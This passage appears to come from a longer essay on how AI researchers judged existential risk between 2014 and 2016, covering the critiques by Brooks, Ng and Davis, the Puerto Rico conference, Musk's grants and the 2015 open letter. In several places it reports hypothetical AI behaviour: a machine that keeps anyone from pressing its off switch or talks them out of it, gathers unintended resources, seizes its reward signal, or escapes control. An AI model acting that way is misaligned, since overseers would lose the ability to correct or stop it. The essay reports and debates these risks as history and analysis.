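Brooks had run MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. His essay for his new company's site, which also appeared on Robohub as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), told people to relax. He wrote that deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress, lets a program sort pictures into cats and non-cats but does not give it any wants. He thought the Roomba was perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world, and it could not tell a person from any other obstacle. He also argued that faster computers alone would not close the gap. People had flown winged aircraft for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch, and that took new mathematics. He wrote that a machine with intentions and a deep understanding of people would take "most likely, centuries".

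In his answer to the 2015 question, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) also argued that when a program labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, people assume it knows everything a person who gave that label would know. But the program can only roughly locate the baby in the picture, and a grotesque collage of baby parts could fool it.

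Brooks's argument is a good warning against hype but a weaker objection to Bostrom. Brooks was arguing against "malevolent" machines that are "intentionally evil", and Bostrom's machine is neither. The philosopher John Searle had made a related mistake in the New York Review of Books, writing that superintelligent computers were no danger because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". A chess program has no motivation in Searle's sense either, but it can still beat a human player. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had once called the Institute silly for pursuing Friendly AI, replied to Searle within weeks (Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*).

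Brooks's dates are also less certain than they sound. In the same essay he called the time scale "a completely open question" and cited a study of 95 predictions in which experts and non-experts had made similar guesses. If nobody knows the time scale, "centuries" is also a guess, and it now looks like a poor one. He rejected the second claim, that people will probably build human-level AI, for any period that matters to people now living. He therefore rejected the fourth as well, calling the worry an "immense waste of time".

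Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars was the more famous version, and he kept using it. He repeated it at a conference in March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, and again in a 2017 talk. He explained why he expected a long wait in the Fusion profile that Splinter carries. Programs that translate English into Chinese had by then been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people did. Ng inferred that the human brain must learn in a very different way that nobody had yet discovered.

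Ng later told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that talk of evil AI was covering up a more serious problem, the loss of jobs. He was still disputing the fourth claim, that work on catastrophe deserves priority now.

Russell answered his colleagues' dismissals in *Human Compatible*, from which *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* is adapted. He thought a fairer comparison for AI research would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Companies were spending heavily to build more capable AI, whereas nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars. This is a good answer to Ng's Mars analogy, but it doesn't address his other point, that nobody could yet do useful work on the problem. Brundage gave that point some support in his otherwise admiring review, where he wrote that Bostrom had not developed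 any of his better solutions in enough detail for anyone to use them soon.

### Davis's review

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, called the book's first three chapters the best survey he had seen of the routes to superintelligence. He then raised four objections to the rest.

Three of Davis's objections concerned power. First, he wrote, Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity that can grow enormously, although nobody knows how it relates to brain size or speed. A machine that runs ten times as fast only saves time, since a slower one could do the same things in ten times as long. Second, more intelligence does not always bring more power. The brains of humanity's ancestors grew a great deal before the last, smaller increase made people dominant, and a superintelligence might be smarter than humans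 without dominating them, as an elephant is smarter than a mouse. Third, Bostrom seemed to assume that a superintelligence could do practically anything, including outwit eight billion people who did not want to be exterminated.

Davis's fourth objection was that ethics is "one of the easier problems facing AI". He argued that a machine that manipulates people must understand what they consider moral, and he could not see why it would then be hard to get it to obey that morality. He proposed choosing some admirable people who are dead, so that the machine cannot manipulate them, and telling it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of."

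Rob Bensinger replied for MIRI in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He called the review one of the more substantive critiques he had seen, but said Davis had overstated Bostrom's claims, since Bostrom offers his equations as illustrations and does not say that intelligence is infinite. An effective altruist who posted *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* thought that Davis had not significantly misrepresented the book. Both can be partly right, because Davis argued that the conclusion relies on the simplification even where Bostrom labels it as one.

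Bensinger's answer on speed is simple arithmetic. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person does about 115 years of thinking in an hour. A slower rival could reach the same results eventually, but in a conflict it would reach them too late. (Bensinger conceded that thinking speed would matter less if an advance depended on building something slow and physical, such as a particle accelerator.)

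He distinguished understanding an ethical value from holding it, since a person can learn what a stranger wants without coming to want it. Timing is also a problem, because if programmers install Davis's rule before the machine understands people, they have to define "disapproved" in code themselves. If they wait until it does, they have to try to correct a powerful machine that already has other goals. Davis's narrower prediction has held up well, since today's language models can describe what most people would disapprove of, but he did not address whether a machine would act on that knowledge.

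Davis took the danger seriously. He wrote that general AI is "certainly" potentially dangerous, which is a mild form of the third claim. He wanted every such machine to have an off switch it could not reach, perhaps one that set off a small grenade. He would even have accepted rules that stopped AI research far short of human intelligence, a stricter precaution than any Russell asked for. He differed from Bostrom mainly on how hard control would be and how urgent the problem was, since he thought such rules would not need to affect any research in the foreseeable future. The off switch is the weakest part of the review. According to Bostrom's third step, the machine has a reason to keep anyone from pressing it, and it could do so by talking them out of it.

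### Norvig, Dietterich and Bengio

Edge's question for 2015 was "What do you think about machines that think?" Brockman collected 182 answers, according to Gizmodo's *Edge Asks The Intellects*. MIRI picked out the 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers, a convenient sample of what technical people were willing to say.

Peter Norvig was Russell's co-author on the textbook that Muehlhauser had cited to Karnofsky, but he was much less worried about the danger than Russell. He thought Good's idea of an intelligence explosion "fetishizes" intelligence as a single superpower. He had recently spent an hour thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he was pretty sure that Bostrom's "speed superintelligence", thinking a thousand times faster, would not have found one either. He added that some problems need more computing power than anyone will ever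 have, however clever the solver is.

Norvig did not dispute human-level AI but doubted the third claim, about the chance of catastrophe. His example of a problem that intelligence may not solve, peace in the Middle East, requires millions of people to agree, but a machine could seize resources without anyone's agreement. Problems that no one can solve would also limit the humans opposing the machine. Bensinger's comparison with chimpanzees applies here too, since chimpanzees are at humanity's mercy even though human power has many limits.

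Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, came closer to Bostrom's view. He broke an intelligence explosion into four steps. A system must run experiments on the world, discover simplifying structures, use them to design new algorithms and machines, and then give those creations the autonomy and resources to do the same. He saw danger only in the last step, and he wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion". He proposed limiting the resources that such a system could pass on, which he thought would be easy because engineers do this whenever they test a new device. He dismissed as science fiction the worry that a devious system would talk people into giving it more. He and Bostrom therefore disagreed about whether a much more intelligent machine could persuade or trick its keepers, and in 2015 neither had any evidence on that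 question.

The most serious doubt about Bostrom's first step came from Yoshua Bengio, in a remark to Popular Science that Brundage quotes. Bengio thought that AI research might one day hit "a kind of wall", because the difficulty of many problems grows exponentially with their size. Human intelligence might face the same wall, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite having bigger brains. He accepted that human-level AI was possible, but suggested that computers might then know far more facts than people without being much more intelligent. He presented this as a hypothesis, and said that nobody knew enough to do more than make informed guesses.

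### Who chose to write

These essays come from people who wanted to publish an opinion, so they leave out researchers who had never thought about the question or found it dull. Brockman's 2015 prompt quoted Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, which probably drew out people with strong reactions in either direction. Three of MIRI's 32 essays were by its own advisors, and one was by its researcher Yudkowsky. A tally of these essays would therefore be very weak evidence of opinion in the field.

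The quality of the objections is more informative than their number. On his website, Muehlhauser lists replies to AI researchers who dismissed the risk and labels the errors he sees in each. He labels LeCun's "Timelines, malevolence confusion", and his label for Brooks is nearly the same. Muehlhauser is an interested party, but the texts by Brooks and Ng support his reading. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) sorted such objections into six categories and blamed many of them on critics' failure to read the literature, on straw men and on the financial interests of people who build AI. He also compared the skeptics to climate change deniers. The comparison goes too far, because it is another flattering explanation of the kind Karnofsky had complained about. It also does not fit Davis, who read the book and sent his review to Muehlhauser for comments before publishing it.

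Researchers with a decisive counterargument had good reason to publish it at this time, because editors were asking for replies to Bostrom's book. Open Philanthropy, reviewing the subject for possible grants, described the arguments in "The Myth of AI" as "broadly representative" of those it had seen against AI risk. Those arguments were mostly about when advanced AI would arrive and whether it would be malevolent. The better objections, from Davis, Norvig and Bengio, gave reasons to doubt how far intelligence can go or how hard AI will be to control, but none was a refutation. This is evidence against Karnofsky's earlier guess about hidden counterarguments, but only moderate evidence, because busy people with a good objection may not write it down.

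## The Puerto Rico conference and the research money that followed

Edge's contributors wrote separately and could ignore one another, but in the first days of January 2015 several dozen people interested in the same questions met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The Future of Life Institute, the volunteer-run nonprofit that Tegmark had co-founded in 2014, organised it with money and help from Tallinn and CSER. Ten days after it ended, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. The meeting therefore left evidence of what researchers said about AI risk and what some people then did about it.

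### Who was in the room

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee of eleven, including Russell, Norvig, the three founders of DeepMind, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel that found the fears of 2009 overblown. So not all the organisers already believed in the danger.

Attendance was by invitation, according to a participant's note on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015), which Bostrom directed. The organizers named their committee but gave no criteria for choosing guests, and they did not make the meeting public until it was over, as a contributor to the forum LessWrong pointed out in *Slides online from The Future of AI*. They admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's talk or statements without permission. This was stricter than the Chatham House Rule, which lets people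 repeat what they heard without identifying the speaker. The organizers' policy probably made people franker, but it also limited the public record to slides that speakers agreed to release and recollections by people who wanted to write, so objections raised informally are the most likely to be missing.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) contains biographies of 77 participants. About 20 belonged to the four institutes that Hawking's newspaper article had named: MIRI, CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute itself. Another 13 worked at Google (including DeepMind) or Vicarious. About a dozen were established academics in AI, including Sutton of the University of Alberta, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, and the presidents of two of the field's main bodies, Dietterich of AAAI and Francesca Rossi of the International Joint Conference on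 Artificial Intelligence. The rest were mostly economists, lawyers, philosophers, investors and graduate students.

LeCun, Bengio, Ng, Brooks and Davis are not on the attendee list, and neither is Norvig, although he was on the committee. Nobody has published the names of those who declined, so it is impossible to tell whether the best-known doubters declined or were never invited. About a quarter of the guests came from organisations that existed partly to address concerns about AI, and most of the prominent critics were absent.

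The guest list is good evidence that the subject had become respectable. The heads of two scientific bodies, professors who had written textbooks and the founders of DeepMind were willing to spend a weekend on it and to appear in a group photograph with Yudkowsky. But the list doesn't show how common any view was among the thousands of AI researchers who were not invited. The AAAI panel had the same weakness, though a scientific society chose its members, while an institute set up to reduce such risks chose the conference guests.

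The programme also covered more than catastrophic risk. Its four main sessions dealt with the effect of AI on jobs, how and when people might create human-level AI, whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction", and the law on matters such as liability when a self-driving car crashes. The organisers asked speakers in the second session to leave machines' goals and ethics for the third, so only the third, at which Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke, was mainly about catastrophe. A guest could have come for the economics or the law without having an opinion about extinction.

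### What the speakers and guests reported

The most quoted account is by Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher who soon became its director. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, he recalled stepping off the plane expecting objections "to the notion that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk". Instead, he found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a shared wish to work on them together. But someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still agree that many challenges lie ahead. Soares was also writing to MIRI's supporters the day before its summer fundraiser began, so he had good reason to describe a turning point.

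Selman's slides from the session on the intelligence explosion are more measured. He reported that the mood had changed since 2009, but added that there was "no consensus on what should be done about this". He thought the mood had changed mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on reasoning and planning methods that assumed something else would supply perceptions, which was now possible. He also pointed out that many researchers had given up on neural networks before the networks succeeded.

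Russell gave the opening overview of the long-term future. In his slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he granted that few AI researchers thought superintelligence was imminent, and concluded that the field "may be running blindfolded towards the biggest event in human history". He also described work that researchers could start at once. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches what a person does and infers which goals would explain it. Russell proposed a cooperative version in which the machine tries to serve the person's goals while still unsure what they are. A risk-averse machine should then act cautiously, because it might be wrong about what the person wants. He listed the obvious difficulties, including that people are inconsistent and weak-willed and have different values. Still, this was a partial answer to Ng's complaint that nobody could yet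 work productively on the problem. It was unclear whether the work would apply to the machines that people eventually built.

Richard Sutton's talk, *Creating Human-level AI*, is the best surviving evidence of disagreement. Sutton is a leading figure in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error to earn rewards. He put the chance of human-level AI at 25 percent by 2030 and 50 percent by 2040, with a 10 percent chance that it would never arrive. That is a confident version of the second claim, that people will probably build it. But he thought the effort to control such machines was itself the danger. He called it the "enslavement problem", and one slide read, "Nevertheless, many here are trying to make slavery work." He argued that superintelligent slaves would become superintelligent adversaries. He recommended that people share power with AI systems through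 laws and institutions, include them in their "circle of empathy", and accept that conventional humans would matter less.

Anyone counting heads would have trouble with Sutton. He expected superhuman machines within many of his listeners' lifetimes and saw a way for things to go badly wrong, so he could count as concerned. He also rejected the remedy that Bostrom, Russell and MIRI were working on. (The same slides extrapolated the steady improvement of Go programs and got a computer world champion in 2025. DeepMind, whose founders were at the conference, beat one of the world's best players in March 2016.)

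Dietterich, who sat on the law panel, had more ordinary doubts. *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (Dietterich, 2015), his Edge essay, sets out his four steps to such an explosion, but he opened it by criticizing the explosion metaphor. He wrote that it suggests researchers handle a kind of "Smartonium" that will run away if enough of it collects in one place, which he called "not an accurate depiction of the risks of AI".

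The organisers also polled the AI researchers present on when human-level AI would be at least 50 percent likely. The median answer was 2045, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, though some guessed hundreds of years or more. The institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* adds that most guessed a date before 2060. Neither gives the number of respondents or the wording of the question. The poll is a fair sign that Ng's "hundreds or thousands of years" was not the typical view at the conference. It is poor evidence about the field, because researchers who expected human-level AI to take centuries had less reason to attend. It also measured only the second claim, and nobody seems to have published a poll of the same people on the chance of catastrophe.

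### Musk's ten million dollars

The institute announced Musk's gift on 15 January 2015. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and he agreed with them. He meant the people who had signed an open letter that grew out of the conference. Musk had been calling AI a possible threat to humanity's existence since the previous autumn, so the researchers had not persuaded him of the risk, but they may have given him somewhere to send the money.

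Musk's gift was large for the field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the yearly budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, so the gift could have funded both for about five years. It is stronger evidence of belief than a tweet, because giving money away is costly, but it is evidence only about Musk, whose views were already well known. CSER (2015), which listed him as an advisor, expected most of the money to go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

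The researchers' applications are more informative in principle. The institute asked for proposals on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", and planned to spend $6 million in the first round. The Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015) reports about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million, roughly 17 times the budget. The institute invited the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by 17 May. At the start of July it announced 37 winners, about one in eight applicants, who would share about $7 million.

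The three hundred applications show that many researchers accepted the first claim, that research on safe and beneficial AI is worth doing, at least when someone else funded it. They are very weak evidence that the applicants expected a catastrophe. Applying took little effort. *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants*, the call as posted by a member of the effective altruism movement, required only 300 to 1,000 words for a first proposal. Researchers apply for grants all the time, and the phrase "robust and beneficial" was broad enough to cover a good deal of work that people were already doing.

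### Why Open Philanthropy added money

Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy contributed a further $1,186,000 to the programme, three years after he had advised donors against giving to the Singularity Institute. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains the decision. The organisation's programme officer Howie Lempel, who had been in Puerto Rico, read the first-round proposals with the help of Dario Amodei, who in 2011 had found the Singularity Institute's concepts too vague. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising projects unfunded. Musk had also required the Future of Life Institute to spend exactly $2 million in each of three years, which made one-year and two-year projects hard to fit in, and the new money avoided that problem.

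Open Philanthropy said its largest doubt was that the research might not help. It also thought the first round had "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than the institute's estimate had implied, and remarked that an organisation asking for money has an incentive to make its applicants look good.

Open Philanthropy's grant was also not an independent endorsement. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Beckstead, who took part in the grant decision. Muehlhauser had by then left MIRI for GiveWell, and Soares shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Dewey later joined Open Philanthropy to run its work on AI risk. These ties don't make the judgment wrong, and Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing them.

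### What the grants paid for

Unlike a grant for better software, a grant for research on catastrophe is evidence about the third claim, but the two are hard to tell apart. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), drafted with help from the conference guests, divided the subject into short-term priorities (economics, law, ethics and reliable systems) and long-term ones, which matter if machines come to surpass people at most mental tasks. But the same fault can appear in both. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container and has the task of cleaning up as much dirt as possible. It will dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. This is a bug in a vacuum cleaner, but the same fault in a superintelligence would be the problem Bostrom describes.

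The institute, Open Philanthropy and the grantees described 12 of the 37 projects in enough detail to sort them roughly.

- Four dealt with machines at or beyond human level. The largest grant of all, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre, which the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) connects with "the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human" machines. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI studied how to keep a superintelligent system's interests in line with human values. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, announced $49,310 for her forecasting project. Selman proposed to use the theory of which problems computers can solve efficiently to ask whether AI could grow far beyond human intelligence, and how fast, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Bart Selman* explains.
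- Three, led by Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano, were about how machines could learn what people value. They belong to both categories, since a household robot needs this too.
- Five were about ordinary reliability, law or economics. Dietterich worked on systems that notice when a situation is unfamiliar, Stefano Ermon on programs that judge their own uncertainty, Manuela Veloso on programs that explain their decisions, Michael Webb on economic effects, and Heather Roff on keeping weapons under human control.

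So a third of these 12 projects bear directly on the third claim, a quarter bear on it partly, and about two-fifths hardly at all. The other 25 projects may divide differently, because the funders picked most of these examples to show the programme's range. The grant amounts give a firmer minimum, since the Oxford–Cambridge centre and MIRI, which received $300,000, together got about a quarter of the $7 million. Both grants went to people who had believed in the danger for years. Nine of the 12 projects were led by people who had been in Puerto Rico.

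Even a grant in the first group does not commit its holder to the third claim. Selman's project, for example, could have supported Bengio's suggestion that intelligence runs into a wall. The institute was also careful about how it presented the programme. In the Future of Life Institute's (2015) announcement, Tegmark said the danger of the "Terminator scenario" was not that it would happen but "that it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

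Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners and that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between the rounds. It suspected this was partly because the institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and a well-funded laboratory might not think a grant of that size worth the paperwork. Lack of interest would have produced the same result. The grants are therefore least informative about the views of deep-learning researchers, whose methods had produced the progress that changed Selman's mind.

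## What signing the 2015 open letter meant

A week after the Puerto Rico conference ended, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that had grown out of it. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), the institute's announcement of 11 January, reported that top AI researchers from industry and academia had signed. Early signers included Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks underlies deep learning. None of the three is on the conference's attendee list. Anyone told in 2012 that experts ignored AI risk could now cite these famous names in reply. But a signature is evidence only of what a person has to believe to sign, and a researcher could sign this letter while believing very little about catastrophe.

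### The letter and the document attached to it

The four-paragraph letter opens with a short history of AI research, then describes a "broad consensus" that the research is progressing steadily and will affect society more and more. The signers thought it possible that AI could help end disease and poverty, and wanted research on how to reap such benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommend work on making AI "robust and beneficial", which they explain as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They end by calling this research important and timely.

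The letter does not contain the words "extinction", "catastrophe" or "superintelligence". Its only reference to the distant future is the name of the AAAI Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which the signers mention as a precedent, and that panel had doubted that anyone would lose control of AI on a large scale. Signers therefore accepted the first of the four claims, that research on safe and beneficial AI is worth doing, but did not have to accept the other three.

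The case for reading more into a signature rests on the attached document, a list of research priorities by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. Most of its examples are short-term, but its long-term section argues that more research is justified now if there is a "non-negligible probability" that researchers will build systems that surpass people at most mental tasks in the foreseeable future. Russell and colleagues argued that few people would confidently call the probability negligible, since eminent scientists had been wrong before. Besides Rutherford's "moonshine", they cited the Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. They added that the probability did not have to be high, because people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen.

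In the insurance comparison, the chance of the house burning down corresponds to the chance that researchers succeed in building such an AI, which is the second claim. Russell and colleagues gave no probability that such an AI would then cause a disaster.

They sorted the long-term research under four headings, which they had also used for the short term.

- Verification means proving that a system meets its specification. This becomes harder if the system rewrites itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a formal system from vouching in the obvious way for another of similar strength.
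- Validity means making sure that a system that meets its specification does not still do something awful. Russell and colleagues pointed out that nobody could turn even a body of law into a goal for a machine, since lawmakers expect people to interpret laws flexibly. They also expected a very capable system that learns from rewards to try to seize control of the reward signal.
- Security includes building "containers" for systems that might misbehave outside them.
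- Control deals with the tendency that Bostrom called instrumental convergence. Russell and colleagues wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist correction, and on why a machine might gather resources nobody meant it to have.

Superintelligence comes up at the end of the section, mostly in quotations. Russell and colleagues quoted the AAAI panel's skepticism about an intelligence explosion, then a 2014 paper by Horvitz for a long-running Stanford study of AI. Horvitz described a concern that superintelligences might escape human control and "would threaten humanity", and asked whether this was possible. Russell and colleagues suggested that new research could extend or criticise the work of groups such as MIRI.

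A signer who had read all twelve pages of the document would have known that some people feared a catastrophe and thought the fear deserved study. But the letter recommends the document only for its "many examples" of useful research, so signing the letter did not mean agreeing with every argument in the document.

### How many people signed

CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 signers on the first day, most of them AI scientists or people already working on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute then let anyone sign online. IFLScience soon found well over a thousand names, many with no affiliation, and the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) put the number at over 6,000. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AI Magazine, AAAI's journal, printed Russell and colleagues' letter in its Winter 2015 issue. The institute's count is now 11,251.

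The institute's page for the letter gives its date as 28 October 2015, more than nine months too late. Galef's announcement on the same website and the news reports are from January. A reader who trusted the October date would think the letter came after the research grants it helped bring about.

The Future of Life Institute says it confirms each signer's email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of its vetting team review each entry. It labels a signature "verified" only when it has been in direct contact with the signer or has found a public declaration of signing. These checks protect well against pranks and forged names, but they do not test whether a signer knows anything about AI.

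Many signers probably did not work in AI. AI Magazine's editor noted that many AAAI Fellows had signed, but so had people who described themselves as artists, filmmakers, health-care professionals and students. The total number of signatures is therefore nearly useless as a measure of expert opinion. The Future of Life Institute's separate list of prominent signers is more relevant, although it too includes about a dozen people from MIRI, CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute. Ng, Brooks and Davis are not on it. Any of them could be among the thousands of other signers, but the institute had good reason to list them if they had signed.

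### What the newspapers made of it

Many journalists made the letter sound much more frightening than it was. Statt's (2015) CNET story, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, opens with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that might one day enslave people. Statt also wrote that the letter "pledges to safely and carefully coordinate progress" in the field. BBC News used the headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*. The signers had pledged nothing, and they had asked for more research.

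Other headlines were Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn* and Gizmodo's *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans*. The news agency AFP was more careful in *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), but its reporter listed "losing control of AI systems" among the letter's concerns, when it appears only in the attached document. The letter and the document have the same title, which may have added to the confusion. The BBC's reporter followed an account of the letter with Hawking's warning from the month before that AI could end the human race. This was fair background because Hawking had signed the letter, but a hurried reader would conclude that the other scientists had endorsed his warning.

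Within days, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticised CNET and the BBC for not quoting any of the researchers who worked on the letter. Bart Selman, who had contributed to both the letter and the attached document, told the magazine that the purpose was to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software prying into an applicant's private data. He said people could worry about an AI takeover, but "it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought "a few people" should study it, much as physicists calculate the effects of some cosmic disaster. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, told the magazine she was alarmed that reporters had concentrated on superintelligence. She said the organisers had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible.

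Popular Science erred in the other direction. Its writer said, without giving any figures, that researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were "in the extreme minority". When Musk donated $10 million, the writer had to add an update admitting to having underplayed the institute's interest in the subject.

Daniel Dewey, who drafted the priorities with Russell and Tegmark, described the same event very differently. In the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015), he was excited that the kind of research his institute had promoted, including Bostrom's book, was winning greater "acceptance in the AI community". So Dewey thought the letter had brought Bostrom's subject into the mainstream, while Selman thought it would reduce the public's interest in the subject. Both could be right, since making a topic sound dull can also make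 it respectable. But if two people who helped to write the documents understood them so differently, outsiders cannot tell from a signature alone which interpretation a signer had in mind.

### What the signers said elsewhere

Fortunately, several signers also published their opinions, so it is possible to check.

LeCun had accepted the second claim a year earlier, when he said in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014) that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time". But he firmly rejected the third. In February 2016 he wrote on Facebook that an "AI Apocalypse" was extremely unlikely, and that any risk of one was at least a few decades away. He wrote that machines could take over only after many stupid engineering mistakes and "ridiculously bad design", which he compared to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. Muehlhauser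 (2016) answered in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* that nobody he knew was worried about malevolent machines, and that he and Bostrom also thought the danger was probably decades away.

Signing was consistent with LeCun's view, since an engineer who thinks only terrible design could cause a disaster has good reason to support research on good design. But he clearly did not accept everything in the attached document. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) argues that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct to make it want to dominate anyone. Russell and colleagues had already explained, in the document's section on control, why a machine without such an instinct might still avoid being switched off.

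Oren Etzioni signed and was just as dismissive of the existential risk. He told GeekWire in 2016 that it was "just way overblown", and that an asteroid was much more likely to wipe out life on Earth than AI was to "turn evil", a danger he thought improbable and hundreds of years away. He did worry about jobs, and AI's effect on jobs is the first research priority in the document attached to the letter. The document also quotes an older paper in which Etzioni and Daniel Weld warned that society would reject autonomous machines unless someone could make them safe. He had held that view for years, so he could sign without changing his mind.

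Dileep George of Vicarious, another early signer, told Popular Science two months later that nobody in the field was close to building anything that should worry the public.

Others who signed the letter believed in the danger. Russell had written that month of "perhaps even species-ending problems", and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had said in a 2011 interview that he ranked AI as the greatest risk of this century. These statements are better evidence of the two men's views than their signatures are. The same is true of any signer who has written on the subject, so a signature is worth using as evidence only when there is nothing better.

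### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton and Bengio are the hardest cases to interpret, because they are now among the best-known people warning of an AI catastrophe, and readers can easily assume they already held those views in 2015.

A few months after the letter, Hinton talked with Bostrom at a conference at the Royal Society in London. According to *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Hinton did not expect AI to arrive for decades, "No sooner than 2070", and put himself "in the camp that is hopeless". When Bostrom asked why, Hinton said that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. He was describing misuse by governments, whereas Bostrom feared a machine that nobody could control. But Hinton was not confident about control either, and told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent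 ones.

Geoffrey Hinton's own account of what changed is mostly about how soon machines might surpass people and how capable they could become. He told RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that at the beginning of 2023 he was trying to make AI use less energy when he realised that digital computers "might actually be superior to biological intelligence". Many copies of one program can share what each learns, which brains cannot do. At a conference reported by MIT Sloan, he explained that he had long thought computer models were weaker than the brain. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely, and Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He now thought they were very close to doing so.

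In 2015 Hinton already held a pessimistic version of the third claim, but he thought the danger was more than half a century away. By his own account, he began to see it as urgent eight years after he signed the letter.

Bengio was more relaxed in 2015 and 2016. Interviewed for *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016), he called machines "so stupid" and said that they improved themselves only very slowly and in very specialised ways. He agreed that people ought to be talking about the eventual consequences of AI, but he worried less about "computers taking over the world" than about misuse, such as bad military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. Bengio has since dated his change of mind to the months after ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. As the forum writer jai recounts, in May 2023 he published "How Rogue AIs may Arise", an essay about autonomous systems that could do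 catastrophic harm to a large part of humanity.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed the letter in 2015, when none of them thought a machine takeover was near. They went on to share the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Their signatures did not indicate how their views on the risk would later differ. By mid-2023 Hinton and Bengio were warning of disaster, while LeCun was calling such warnings "ridiculous".

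### How far one signature should move a reader

A little arithmetic shows why the wording matters so much. The example is illustrative, and none of its percentages comes from data.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking that 20 percent of AI researchers fear a catastrophe. Suppose also that 60 percent of the researchers who fear one would sign a mild letter like the one of 2015, and that 40 percent of the others would sign it too, because they like the idea of reliable machines. Out of 1,000 researchers, 200 are fearful and 120 of those sign. The other 800 are not, and 320 of those sign. So the chance that a signer picked at random fears a catastrophe is

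0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 27%.

The signature has moved the reader from 20 percent to 27 percent. Now suppose that the statement names extinction, so that only 50 percent of the fearful researchers sign, and 5 percent of the others. Then 100 fearful researchers sign and only 40 of the rest, and the chance is

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71%.

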